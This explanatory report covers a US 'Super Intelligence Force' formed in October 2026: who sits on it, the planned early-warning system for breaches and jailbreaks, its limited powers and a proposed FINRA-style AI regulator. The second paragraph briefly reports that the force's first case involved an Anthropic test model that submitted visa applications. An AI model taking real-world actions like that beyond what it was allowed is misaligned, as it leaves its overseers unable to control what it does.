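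President Trump announced the government's current AI task force in October 2026, after meeting the leaders of the largest American AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, defence undersecretary Emil Michael and Scott Kupor. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

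In mid-October the leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. The announced system does not require companies to report training runs or compute.

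The force doesn't appear to have its own power to issue subpoenas, inspect data centres, stop training or impose fines. Its first official meeting, on October 15, did not cover new laws or rules. The force builds on an accord that AI executives signed in September, which Trump has called "morally binding". If a company ignored the force's demand, the members' agencies would have to act under their existing powers. The FTC, for example, can order companies to file special reports and can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, but exceeding a compute cap is neither unfair nor deceptive.

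At that meeting, the force adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The last subject could include compute reporting, though the announcement doesn't mention it.

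The administration has also considered a body with stronger powers. In July 2026, Claims Journal reported a plan for an independent AI regulator under the SEC, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA can demand records from its members and expel those that refuse, and most firms that deal with the public can't operate without membership. An AI regulator could gain similar powers over developers if membership were required for training above 10²⁵ operations. However, the July plan was about vetting models' safety, and officials had not decided how to fund the regulator or what role the SEC would play.
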